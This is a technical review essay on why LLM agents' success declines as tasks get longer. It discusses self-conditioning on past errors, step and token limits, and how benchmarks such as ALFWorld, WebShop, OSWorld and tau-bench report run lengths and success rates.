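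Seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families each attempted this task 100 times and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half its runs. A model with a constant per-turn reliability of 0.99 would take 69 turns to reach that point, so Qwen3-32B must have averaged about 0.955 or less. Larger models lasted for more turns than smaller ones, even when both were almost perfect at the start.

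The near-perfect first turn makes the decline look a little worse than it is, because the first turn is slightly easier than later ones. The total starts at zero, so the first turn requires a lookup but no real addition. Later turns involve the same kind of step but add to a larger total, which often has three digits after a few turns and typically does by turn 100.

Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of a step separately to find out which one causes the errors. Over many turns, models were almost perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two given numbers. When they had to add a given number to their own running total, their accuracy declined slowly, though they still did much better than on the full task. The hard part seems to be keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

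### Errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of single turns. They counted a turn as correct if the new total followed from the model's last reported total, even if that total was wrong. This way, one early mistake didn't make every later turn count as an error. Accuracy on this measure still fell as runs went on.

During a run, the record of the conversation gets longer and fills up with the model's own mistakes, and either could lower accuracy. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record to change the share of earlier answers that were wrong, and always measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers the record contained, the worse the models did, even though the turn and the length of the record stayed the same. They call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because language models learn to continue a text in the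 way it has gone so far.

The version with an error-free record measures the hazard rate at turn 100, which is the chance of a first error at that turn. The smaller models were less accurate there than at the start, so their hazard rose, although the larger totals may account for some of this. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3) were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was error-free, so their hazard was close to flat over 100 turns. They still did worse when the record contained errors.

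Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason that way. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct results, or because the software deleted their earlier reasoning from the context, so they treated each turn afresh. Telling Gemma3 models to think step by step didn't remove the effect. Asking models to recheck their previous total didn't either, because the checks used up the available context or introduced new mistakes.

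A newer experiment found that an old error can also make later answers wrong without causing new errors. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3-8B process 400 records one at a time without reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far, copy a code and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead. The count was right on all 8,000 steps of 20 runs. Serval then raised the count in the model's own answer by 10 at about step 100. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

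The model in this experiment kept adding one correctly, so it made no further errors by Sinha and colleagues' single-turn measure, even though it had failed by any measure of the whole task. Researchers who report accuracy per step have to state which kind of measure they used.

Serval also shows how easily harder steps can produce a rising hazard. The chance of a first mistake in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. But a code can't reappear after a gap of 300 steps until the run is at least that long, so the hardest duplicates all came late. Among codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, the model missed 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second, so its miss rate on these didn't rise. In the second half it also missed 28 of the 160 codes that reappeared after 150 or 300 steps.

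The remaining errors were false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a duplicate. It made 1 in the first half and 39 in the second. By the second half it had seen many more codes that it could confuse with a new one, so this increase too may have come from the step getting harder rather than the model getting worse.

It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters for agents in richer environments. Sinha and colleagues reviewed published failures that other researchers had annotated, looking for agents that repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged their own progress. They estimated that 48% of the failures in ALFWorld and 33% of those in WebShop resembled self-conditioning. These percentages are probably too high, since an agent may also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know any better, like the planner in VirtualHome that kept trying to sit on a chair without walking to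 it.

### Many steps in one reply

A researcher can also lengthen the task within a turn by naming several words at once and asking only for the final total. Even the largest models failed beyond about six words per turn when they did not write out their reasoning, but some could handle hundreds when they did. The table gives the largest number of words per turn at which each model was right at least 80% of the time, and the error rate per word that this implies if an error is equally likely at each word.

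| Model | Words in one reply | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four models are from 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them. Cost limited the tests to 20 to 50 runs per model, so each count could be off by almost a factor of two. GPT-5's lead is much larger than that, but the difference between Claude 4 Sonnet and Grok 4 could easily be due to chance.

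These lengths don't apply to tasks in which the model acts many times. Sinha and colleagues kept the total number of words fixed but split them into many short turns or a few long ones. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3-12B did best at either extreme and badly in between. The difficulty of a fixed number of steps can therefore depend on how many the model has to take per turn, and the best division differs between models.

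### Four synthetic tasks

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Shubhra Mittal tested nine models on four kinds of task over 10,664 runs. In one, the model keeps several account balances up to date. In another, it tracks a variable through a series of assignments, some of them irrelevant. In a third, it applies a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, which is the closest to what agents do, it follows a hidden chain for a given number of links and can only learn where each link leads by calling a tool. The table shows how often seven of the models succeeded on this fourth task.

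| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |

These are mostly old or small models, and current ones would probably get much further. The shape of the decline is still useful. A change of topic can't explain the decline, because a chain of 16 links needs exactly the same action as a chain of 2.

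Seven of the nine models, not eight as Mittal writes, were at or near the maximum on two links. Six have 100% in the table, and the seventh is Llama-3.1-8B. Contrary to another claim about the table, success did not fall steadily with length for every model. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did better on four links than on two, and Qwen2.5-7B did better on 16 than on four. Chance may explain some of this. Every figure is a multiple of one fifteenth, so there were probably 15 runs per cell. With that many runs, DeepSeek-V3's 27% has a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 52%.

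Mittal compared three shapes of decline for each model on each kind of task: the constant-reliability curve *p*ᴴ, a straight line, and a threshold beyond which success collapses. The constant-reliability curve fit best in 28 of 36 cases. This is weaker support than it seems, because the best of three shapes can still fit badly. A curve is also easy to fit when a model fails at every length, as the smallest model did on the hidden chain.

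Qwen2.5-72B, a strong model, departs far from the curve. Its success holds up for longer than the formula predicts and then drops faster. The constant reliability that best fits its results is about 0.955, which predicts 14, 12, 10 and 7 successes out of 15 at the four lengths. The actual counts appear to be 15, 15, 13 and 2, so a test using only two and four links would have shown no failures.

Step accuracy within long runs falls from 0.58 to 0.44, which is compatible with a constant hazard. If every step had a reliability of 0.90 and the agent never recovered from an error, average accuracy on a 32-step task would fall much further, from about 0.56 over the first 11 steps to 0.06 over the last 11. The smaller fall in the data more likely comes from pooling easy cases, in which accuracy stays high throughout, with hard ones.

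Pooling also explains an apparent inconsistency in Mittal's projections. Mittal reports a mean per-step reliability of 0.61 and uses the formula to project success at the typical lengths of well-known benchmarks, starting with 42% at 8 steps. But 0.61 to the eighth power is about 0.02, or 2%. The reported figures make sense if Mittal applied the formula to each case separately and then averaged the results. The last column of the table shows this calculation for an invented mixture with the same mean, in which 24% of cases have a reliability of 1, 28% have 0.945 and 48% have 0.22.

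| Steps | Reported projection | 0.61 to that power | Average over the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 2% | 42% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 36% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 33% |
| 30 | 30% | almost 0% | 29% |
| 100 | 24% | almost 0% | 24% |

Other mixtures would fit as well, but any mixture that reaches 24% at 100 steps must have almost perfect reliability in about a quarter of cases. The projection therefore does not describe any single agent. Its successes at 100 steps come mostly from cases in which the model hardly ever failed at the lengths tested, and it assumes that this reliability would continue on longer tasks. It also assumes that a step in a benchmark such as OSWorld is as risky as an edit to a short piece of text, which nothing in the experiment supports.

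### Step count against context length

A longer task usually gives the model more text to read, so success may fall because of the added text rather than the added steps. Mittal tried to separate the two effects on the three tasks without tools by presenting the same instructions in three ways. In the natural version, the model got one instruction per turn and could see the whole history. In the compressed version, it also got one instruction per turn, but saw only the recent turns and a record of the current state. In the version the paper calls padded, it got all the instructions in a single message.

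As the number of steps grew, success fell clearly faster in the compressed version than in the natural one. In the single message, it fell at about the same rate as in the natural version but started lower. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by 0.64 in the natural version, 0.50 in the compressed one and 0.67 in the single message, so one doubling would take a model that succeeds 80% of the time to 72%, 67% and 73% respectively. Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline, not the length of the context.

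Success fell even in the compressed version, where the visible history did not grow with the number of steps, so a growing text isn't necessary for a decline. But the experiment doesn't show that a longer text does no harm, because limiting the history also removed some of the model's earlier work, and that loss could explain the steeper fall. Success also fell in the single-message version, so splitting the work into turns isn't necessary for a decline either.

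Sinha and colleagues got the opposite result when they cut the history. Gemma3-12B kept its running total correct for longer when its context included fewer of its earlier turns. The two findings are compatible, because a running total depends only on the last total and the next number, so older turns add nothing useful and some contain mistakes. A shorter history presumably helps only if it removes more mistakes than useful information.

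Serval's experiment is better suited to the question because it adds text while keeping the number of steps at 400. A block of irrelevant text appeared before each record and was removed afterwards, so the prompt at step 100 was only about 14% longer. The count, which had never failed before, failed in all 20 runs. Copying codes and adding numbers did not get clearly worse. Adding a list of the codes already seen lengthened the prompt by just 7% but made the count even worse than the irrelevant text did.

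So a model can succeed or fail at the same number of steps depending on what else it reads, and its success doesn't simply fall as the amount of text grows. The experiment tested only one small model without reasoning, and larger models may be harder to distract, but the result is enough to rule out step count as the only cause. Chen and colleagues' distinction between task length and context length is still right as a definition, but in practice an experiment has to vary the two separately to show which one matters.

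### Longer versions of ordinary tasks

Wang, Bai and colleagues built a benchmark called HORIZON to apply the same approach to more realistic tasks involving websites, an operating system, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. They start with short tasks and increase the intrinsic horizon, which is the smallest number of effective actions that completes the task.

*Depth extension* inserts steps that even a perfect agent couldn't skip. An operating-system task might gain one or two permission checks at each level, and a database task two or three filtering operations. If *H*\* is the intrinsic horizon and *s* the level, then

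*H*\*(*s*) = *H*\*(base) + Δ(*s*),

where Δ(*s*) grows with every level. *Breadth extension* joins *s* separate tasks into one, which gives

*H*\*(*s*) = *H*₁\* + *H*₂\* + … + *H*ₛ\* + ε(*s*).

The last term covers extra work that the combination creates, such as checking that the robot hasn't knocked over the first stack of cubes while building the second.

The researchers ran GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks, for over 3,100 runs in total. Success dropped sharply in all four fields as tasks got longer, but at different points. On web tasks it collapsed when the tasks were lengthened only slightly, while on operating system and database tasks it stayed moderate at greater lengths. The robot results, which run from the shortest tasks to the longest, are the most detailed.

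| Level | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Next | 40.7% | 25.9% |
| Next | 25.9% | 11.1% |
| Longest | 7.4% | 3.7% |

Compounding errors can't explain this if each level adds one more task like the first. From compounding alone, Claude 4 Sonnet would still complete 93% of the double tasks, 89% of the triple ones and 86% of the quadruple ones. Something must have made the later parts much harder than the first.

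In the robot test, the model was given the cubes' starting positions and had to write the entire list of movements in advance. The simulator then carried out the list without returning any results to the model. In one failed plan, the robot goes to grasp a second cube while it is still holding the first. An agent that received the result of each action might have put the first cube down. The fall in success therefore measures how well the models plan without feedback, and success could fall much more slowly for an agent that acts step by step.

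#### What the levels mean

The steepness of the other declines is hard to judge because *s* has more than one meaning. Wang, Bai and colleagues first define it as the number of nested subgoals or decisions in a task, so a plain sequence of actions has *s* = 1 however long it is. In breadth extension *s* is the number of tasks joined together, and in the published curves it is the number of high-level subtasks. Five errands done one after another would have *s* = 1 under the first definition and *s* = 5 under the other two. Wang, Bai and colleagues also describe the database tasks as deepened in one place and as joined together in another. Under all of these definitions *s* is something other than the number of steps, so the curves don't give a per-step reliability.

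The comparison between levels is also less controlled than the paper claims. The levels seem to use separate task sets of equal size, although the paper describes them as nested, with each level containing all the tasks of the level below plus some longer ones. Claude 4 Sonnet completed 96.3% of the shortest robot tasks, so if those made up half of the next set, its success rate there would be at least 48%. The reported figure is 25.9%. All the robot results are also multiples of 1/27, which fits nine tasks run three times at each level. Separate sets make the figures easier to interpret, but the longer tasks could differ from the shorter ones in more than length.

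For the websites and the operating system, the researchers began with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a trial run. This is a sensible check that the tasks are possible, but it also selects some that the model completed by luck. If half the available tasks had a true success rate of 95% and half had 50%, those that passed a single trial would have an average success rate of about 80%. The model would then fail the extended versions fairly often even if length had no effect, so anyone who used the perfect trial scores as the baseline would overestimate the effect of length.

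### Whether joined tasks make one long task

METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, rejects the assumption behind breadth extension that several short tasks in a row amount to a long one. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. The test is whether the work splits easily into independent pieces, and these problems could be divided among a thousand people or a thousand copies of a model. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

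Other researchers join short problems but make them depend on one another. *R-Horizon* (2025) links existing problems in this way and reports that even the most advanced reasoning models it covers did significantly worse on the chains. *h1*, a 2026 conference paper, builds chains of any length from simple problems and uses them for training. The problems in such a chain can't be solved in parallel. But each problem is still short and requires no memory of the earlier ones beyond the answer that was passed on, so solving a long chain is not much like debugging.

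GPT-5's total over 2,176 words isn't a long task by METR's test either, because two people could each add up half the numbers and then combine their totals. Sinha and colleagues recognise that a model might do something similar internally, so they repeated the test with a chain of small matrices to multiply, which is harder to do in parallel. Models without written reasoning couldn't multiply even two matrices. People could still divide up that chain by multiplying each half separately and then multiplying the two results. The version with one word per turn can't be divided this way, because the model has to answer before it knows the next word.

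The dispute matters less if we ask how joining the tasks affects the agent. Suppose it completes each of two tasks 90% of the time when given them separately. If it completes both 81% of the time when given them together, joining them has only added a second chance to fail. In that case, a score that requires a thousand correct answers in a row will be close to zero for almost any agent because of the scoring rule, and the share of correct answers would be more informative. If the agent completes both only 50% of the time, the tasks must be interfering with each other, perhaps because it forgets one or because its work on the first makes the second harder.

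Researchers can measure this interference directly by comparing success on the joined task with the product of the success rates on its parts. In HORIZON's robot tests, the gap between 93% and 25.9% would be a very large interference effect if the second part, done alone, was as easy as the first. A benchmark that also ran the parts separately would show whether it was.

### Fewer steps for the same puzzle

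An experimenter can also change how many actions a task takes without changing the task itself. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, first built tasks that follow the same rules and require the same kind of reasoning but take different numbers of actions. They then looked for ways to reduce the number of actions needed.

They studied training and found that greater length alone made it unstable, for which they give two reasons. The first is that an agent learning by trial and error needs occasional successes to learn from. If an untrained agent gets each step right 80% of the time, it will complete 33% of 5-step tasks but only about 1% of 20-step tasks. The second is that a single result at the end of a run doesn't show which of the agent's many actions caused it.

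Kim and colleagues shortened the tasks either by letting the agent use actions that each combine several smaller ones or by breaking the goal into subgoals. According to the lay summary of *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, both methods made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Agents trained on shorter tasks could often handle longer ones without further training.

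Nie and colleagues found much less of this. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on correct solutions to a four-step workflow, then tested it on versions with 8 and 16 steps. It completed every four-step task, a quarter of the eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. Compounding errors explain these results well. When the researchers put the model on the correct path beyond the fourth step, it chose the right action 69% of the time in the eight-step version and 50% of the time in the 16-step version. At 69% per step, it would complete four more steps about 22% of the time. At 50% per step, it would almost never complete twelve more.

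Reliability beyond step four may have been low because the model had never seen a fifth step in training, because the results of earlier steps had accumulated in its input, or both. Nie and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate the number of steps from the amount of accumulated material. Their experiment also differs from Kim and colleagues' in how the agents learned. Training a model to copy solutions that always end at step four does little to teach it how to continue, whereas bundled actions and subgoals may teach a pattern that repeats for as long as necessary.

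Bundling actions into larger ones reduces the number of steps an agent needs to solve a Sudoku without changing the grid, so a step count depends on both the task and the available actions. If bundling only changed the unit of counting, success wouldn't improve. An agent that gets each small action right 99% of the time completes a 20-action puzzle 82% of the time. If the actions are grouped in fours, each bundle should succeed 96% of the time, and all five bundles should still succeed 82% of the time.

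The agent does better only if a bundle is more reliable than its four actions together. It can be, either because a program carries out the bundle without error or because the agent makes one choice instead of four and has fewer chances to change its plan. If each of the five bundles were as reliable as one small action, success would rise to 95%. ALFWorld's "go to fridge 1" is such a bundle because a controller handles the walking. A benchmark with larger actions therefore has fewer steps and may also leave less of the work to the agent.

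## Step limits and the length of recorded runs

Few researchers have run controlled experiments on length, but almost every evaluation logs how many steps each run took. These logs record realized length, which the evaluator's step limit can cut short. Logs from a single environment can still help explain why agents fail.

### Averages over successes and over all runs

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents*, Zhen, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to act on short summaries of its progress instead of the full history. They tested it on 134 ALFWorld tasks that it had not trained on, with a limit of 50 steps.

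| Type of task | Tasks | Success rate | Average steps, successes | Average steps, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean an object and place it | 31 | 100% | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Place one object | 24 | 100% | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Examine an object under a lamp | 18 | 100% | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Cool an object and place it | 21 | 100% | 15.7 | 15.7 |
| Heat an object and place it | 23 | 100% | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| Place two objects | 17 | 82.4% | 21.8 | 26.6 |

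The two averages differ only for the two-object tasks, because the agent completed all the others. It completed 14 of the 17 two-object tasks in about 305 steps altogether, while all 17 runs took about 452. The three failed runs therefore took about 147 steps, or 49 each, which is almost the limit, so the average of 26.6 steps across all 17 runs depends partly on the limit. If the limit had been 100 and the same three runs had failed there, the average would have been about 36.

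Averaging only the successes avoids this problem but leaves out the three tasks the agent found hardest. An agent that fails every long task can have a very low average.

*AttnSR* (2026) shows that both averages can be misleading. It compares two versions of a Qwen model on 274 ALFWorld tasks. One version was trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and the other also received rewards for individual steps.

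| | Ordinary training | With step rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 250 | 266 |
| Average steps, all runs | 19.3 | 15.5 |
| Average steps, successes | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| Average steps, failures | 103.8 | 109.1 |
| Average steps, 246 tasks that both completed | 11.2 | 12.0 |

With step rewards, the average length of all runs fell by a fifth because the model failed less often, and failed runs are very long. The ordinary version's 24 failures were 9% of its runs but took 47% of its steps. On the tasks that both versions completed, the model with step rewards took slightly longer, so the lower average is not evidence that it learned shorter solutions.

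The average over successes rose partly because the model with step rewards completed 20 tasks that the other version failed. These took about 21 steps each, so completing more of the hard tasks made the model look slower. Comparing only the tasks that both versions completed removes this effect, but it leaves out tasks that were too hard for either of them. Medians are less sensitive than means to a few very long failures. A third version, which completed 70% of the tasks, had a median of 11 steps and a mean of 37.

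Failed runs can also be shorter than successful ones. Two types of ScienceWorld task show the contrast in Zhen and colleagues' tests, which again had a limit of 50 steps.

| Type of task | Average progress score | Average steps, successes | Average steps, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grow fruit | 43.4 | No successes | 46.4 |
| Mix a tertiary colour of paint | 54.4 | 16.8 | 13.7 |

The agent never managed to grow fruit, so an average over successful runs would leave out this task type, although its runs were among the longest. In the paint-mixing tasks, failed runs ended early and lowered the average number of steps. *EMPIRIC* (2026), a study of robot planning, warns that a low average doesn't show that an agent is efficient, because failed runs can end early.

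The step limit also caps the average length of successful runs. ScienceWorld's own solver takes 108 steps on average to boil a substance, but the successful boiling runs in Zhen and colleagues' tests averaged 45. That average could not have exceeded 50, because any run that needed more than 50 steps counted as a failure.

All three failures in the ALFWorld results were on two-object tasks, which are the longest. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since three failures scattered at random over the 134 tasks would all fall among the two-object tasks only about 0.2% of the time. But length may not be the cause either. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) also allowed 50 steps, and one of its models completed all 41 two-object tasks but only 15 of 39 heating tasks. That model's failures evidently had more to do with heating than with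 length.

### Limits in recent studies

Evaluators set quite different step limits for the same environment, sometimes even within one study. In *RLAnything*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) allow agents 60 steps in ALFWorld during testing but 40 during training.

| Study | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 50 steps | 15 steps |
| Zhen and colleagues | 50 steps | Not tested |
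| Liu and colleagues | 50 steps | 30 steps |
| Wang, Xie and colleagues | 60 steps in tests, 40 in training | Not tested |
| *AttnSR* | No step limit, 32,768 tokens | No step limit, 32,768 tokens |

A limit of 15 steps is tight for WebShop. The human shopper who took 17 steps to buy a pillow cover would have failed under that limit but passed with a limit of 30.

A token limit also limits the number of steps. The failed ALFWorld runs in *AttnSR* averaged slightly over 100 steps, presumably because the text filled the available context at roughly that point. An agent that wrote more at each step would fill the context in fewer steps.

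Limits can also change between measurements of the same agent. During training on the desktop benchmark OSWorld, Wang, Xie and colleagues set a limit of 30 steps for progress checks, then 50 for the final test. Some of the difference between the last check and the final result could therefore come from the higher limit.

To see how a step limit affects the measured horizon, suppose an agent attempts ten tasks that require 8 steps and ten that require 16. In each group, it makes an unrecoverable mistake on two tasks and eventually completes the other eight. The longer tasks it completes take it exactly twice as many steps as the shorter ones.

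| Required length | Steps taken in the eight successful runs | Success, limit 30 | Success, limit 50 | Success, limit 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 22, 28 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 16 | 16, 20, 24, 28, 32, 36, 44, 56 | 40% | 70% | 80% |

On the 16-step tasks, raising the step limit from 30 to 50 increases the success rate from 40% to 70%, although the agent does nothing differently. Success seems to halve when the required length doubles if the limit is 30, but it doesn't fall if the limit is 60.

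A limit that grows in proportion to the required length avoids this problem, and *CausGround*'s limits in VirtualHome were close to proportional. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience, instead allows a fixed number of steps beyond the shortest path, normally three. This margin is generous for short tasks but strict for long ones. An agent that always takes 25% more steps than necessary would complete a 12-step task in 15 steps, just within the limit, but would need 25 steps for a 20-step task and fail.

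*EmbodiedCLBench* also varied the allowance from zero to six extra steps, and success rose as the allowance grew. With no extra steps, an agent without earlier experience completed no tasks, while the same agent with earlier experience in its prompt completed 15%. A limit this strict tests whether the agent can find the shortest solution, which is much harder than completing the task.

### Raising the limit on computers and websites

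For agents that operate a desktop computer, raising the step limit sometimes makes little difference. *OS-Symphony* (2026) reports that Agent S3, an agent built on GPT-5, completed 54.1% of tasks on the original OSWorld with a limit of 50 steps and 56.6% with a limit of 100. OSWorld has roughly 370 tasks, so each figure has a standard error of about 2.6 points, and the 2.5-point gain could be due to chance.

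Extra steps may not help, possibly because agents stop before using them. In the logs of OS-Symphony's own agent, most runs with a limit of 100 steps ended within 15, whether they succeeded or failed. The agent tended to stop early, confident that it had finished, when it could have used the remaining steps to check its work.

Long web tasks gave the opposite result. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 tasks that involve several live websites, such as comparing products or planning a trip. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of them by step 100, 59.5% by step 150 and 76.5% by step 200. The published headline figure is the one for step 100, so a reader who knew only that figure would think the model failed most of these tasks.

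At 200 steps, 14.5% of the runs were still unfinished. If none of those had yet succeeded, removing the limit could raise the success rate to at most 91%, because the remaining 9% of runs had already ended in failure.

Average run length would not have shown any of this. In the main results, Opus 4.6 averaged 81 steps and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, averaged 77 but completed only 1% of the tasks. Jang and colleagues also measure efficiency as the progress score per step. GPT-5.4-mini, which completed 10.5% of tasks, scores slightly higher than Opus 4.6 on this measure because its runs were about half as long.

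*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has 108 much longer desktop tasks and uses limits of 150, 300 and 500 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps for tasks in the original OSWorld, so a limit of 50 or 100 steps would be far too low. With a limit of 500 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a progress score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%.

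In *OSWorld 2.0*, the success rate drops almost to zero on the longest tasks, while progress scores stay high. This could happen because agents ran out of steps near the end or because they overlooked one requirement early on. *OSWorld 2.0* favours the second explanation, reporting that agents lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, and spent less than 7% of their steps finding and repairing their own errors. Measuring how much the step limit contributed would require knowing when the successful runs in each length group finished.

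### Cumulative success by step

A graph of cumulative success shows when the successful runs finished. For *N* runs, the cumulative success rate at step *k* is

*S*(*k*) = (number of runs that succeeded in *k* steps or fewer) / *N*.

*EMPIRIC* plots a curve of this kind. Failed runs stay in the denominator, so the curve never falls, and it ends at the ordinary success rate.

If the agent would behave the same way under any limit, *S*(*k*) is also the success rate it would have had with a limit of *k*, so one set of runs with a high limit gives the results for every lower limit. In the invented example above, *S*(30) is 40% and *S*(50) is 70% for the 16-step tasks. But an agent that knows its limit might hurry when few steps remain, and the curve would then underestimate its success at lower limits.

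If the success rate is still rising at the step limit, some of the failed runs would probably have succeeded with more steps. Claude Opus 4.6 on *Odysseys* is a clear example. If the success rate levels off well before the limit, the remaining runs had gone wrong and more steps would have helped little.

When the curve is flat, the failing agents may have stopped early, as OS-Symphony's agent often did, or continued without progress until the evaluator stopped them. Counting the failed runs that reached the limit distinguishes these cases. The failed ALFWorld runs in *AttnSR* continued without progress, since they lasted about 100 steps when a typical success took 11 to 13.

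*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) reports cumulative success rates by turn for two fairly small open models on the airline and retail tasks in tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark. In each turn, the agent makes one tool call or sends one message. GPT-OSS-20B was limited to 15 turns and GLM-4-9B to 30.

| Model and domain | By turn 5 | By turn 10 | By turn 15 | By turn 20 | By turn 30 |
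|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 16.0% | 22.7% | 22.7% | Past its limit | Past its limit |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 4.1% | 20.3% | 21.2% | Past its limit | Past its limit |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 2.7% | 14.7% | 22.0% | 26.7% | 28.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 1.2% | 2.9% | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

On airline tasks, GPT-OSS-20B gained nothing after turn 10, while GLM-4-9B roughly doubled its success rate between turns 10 and 30. GPT-OSS-20B would lead by 8 points with a limit of 10 turns, but GLM-4-9B leads by 6 with the limits Sah and colleagues used. Each airline figure comes from 150 runs, so either lead could be due to chance. GLM-4-9B's 22.0% success rate is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives 17.3% at 15 turns.

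Sah and colleagues conclude that a limit of 15 turns doesn't hold GPT-OSS-20B back, because they list the same success rates at 20 and 30 turns as at 15. But the evaluators stopped the runs at 15 turns, so the rates couldn't have risen after that. Better evidence is that the success rate had almost stopped rising before the limit. On retail tasks, it rose by only 0.9 points over the last five turns, even though at least half the runs used all 15. Most of the runs that reached the limit were probably far from success.

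A separate experiment tested this by running GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks with limits of 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 turns. It completed 3.2% of tasks with a limit of 15 turns and 5.2% with a limit of 30, and higher limits brought no further gain. If each of the 115 tasks ran three times, as in the main experiment, these rates correspond to 11 and 18 successes in 345 runs, so even this small gain could be due to chance. Sah and colleagues conclude that the model fails because of its reasoning, not a lack of turns.

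A discrepancy with the main experiment weakens this result. There, the same model completed 21.2% of the same retail tasks with 15 turns, over six times as many as in this experiment. Sah and colleagues attribute the difference to randomness in the simulated customer, but it is far too large for that, so something else in the setup must have changed. The model may have been failing for a reason that extra turns could not fix, and they might help more in a setup where it works normally.

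Partial scores can be recalculated at several limits in the same way, but unlike cumulative success, they can fall as an agent continues. *SceneActBench* (2026), which tests agents that edit three-dimensional scenes, scored saved states from each run at limits from 10 to 150 steps. Overall scores rose by 12.0 to 27.7 points, depending on the system, and the systems' ranking changed. Scores on camera placement tasks rose by an average of 51.3 points. On tasks with jointed objects, the change ranged from a gain of 6.1 points to a loss of 3.0. Scores may have fallen because some agents spoiled work they had already done.

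## Comparing environments with different average step counts

The same agents sometimes succeed more often in environments where their runs are longer. In *GraphACM*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran three models ten times on each of 134 ALFWorld tasks, 168 AppWorld tasks and 200 WebShop tasks. They mainly wanted to know whether agents that behave the same way every time succeed more often, but they also published success rates and average run lengths.

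| Model | ALFWorld | AppWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 80.5%, 21.7 steps | 63.3%, 28.4 steps | 42.4%, 10.5 steps |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.0%, 25.3 steps | 56.4%, 22.8 steps | 40.1%, 11.5 steps |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.9%, 33.2 steps | 65.3%, 15.9 steps | 43.6%, 13.1 steps |

All three models have their shortest runs and their lowest success rates in WebShop. Averaged over the models, success rises from 42% at 12 steps in WebShop to 62% at 22 steps in AppWorld and 67% at 27 steps in ALFWorld. A straight line fitted to all nine results rises by about 0.9 percentage points per extra step, which makes longer tasks look easier.

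The rise comes from differences between the environments. Within ALFWorld, the trend reverses, and the most successful model has the shortest runs while the least successful has the longest. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. In AppWorld, the most successful model also has the shortest runs, but the least successful one doesn't have the longest. The three success rates in WebShop are too close for their order to mean much.

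The trend within ALFWorld isn't evidence that longer tasks are harder, either. All three models attempted the same 134 tasks, so the required lengths were the same for each model. The averages differ mostly because failing agents keep going until they reach the limit of 50 steps. On tasks that a model failed more often than not, its runs averaged 46 to 48 steps, compared with 15 to 23 on the others. GPT-5.4-mini averaged 12 more steps than Qwen3.8-27B, and its extra failures would explain about 8 of those steps if every failed run took 47.

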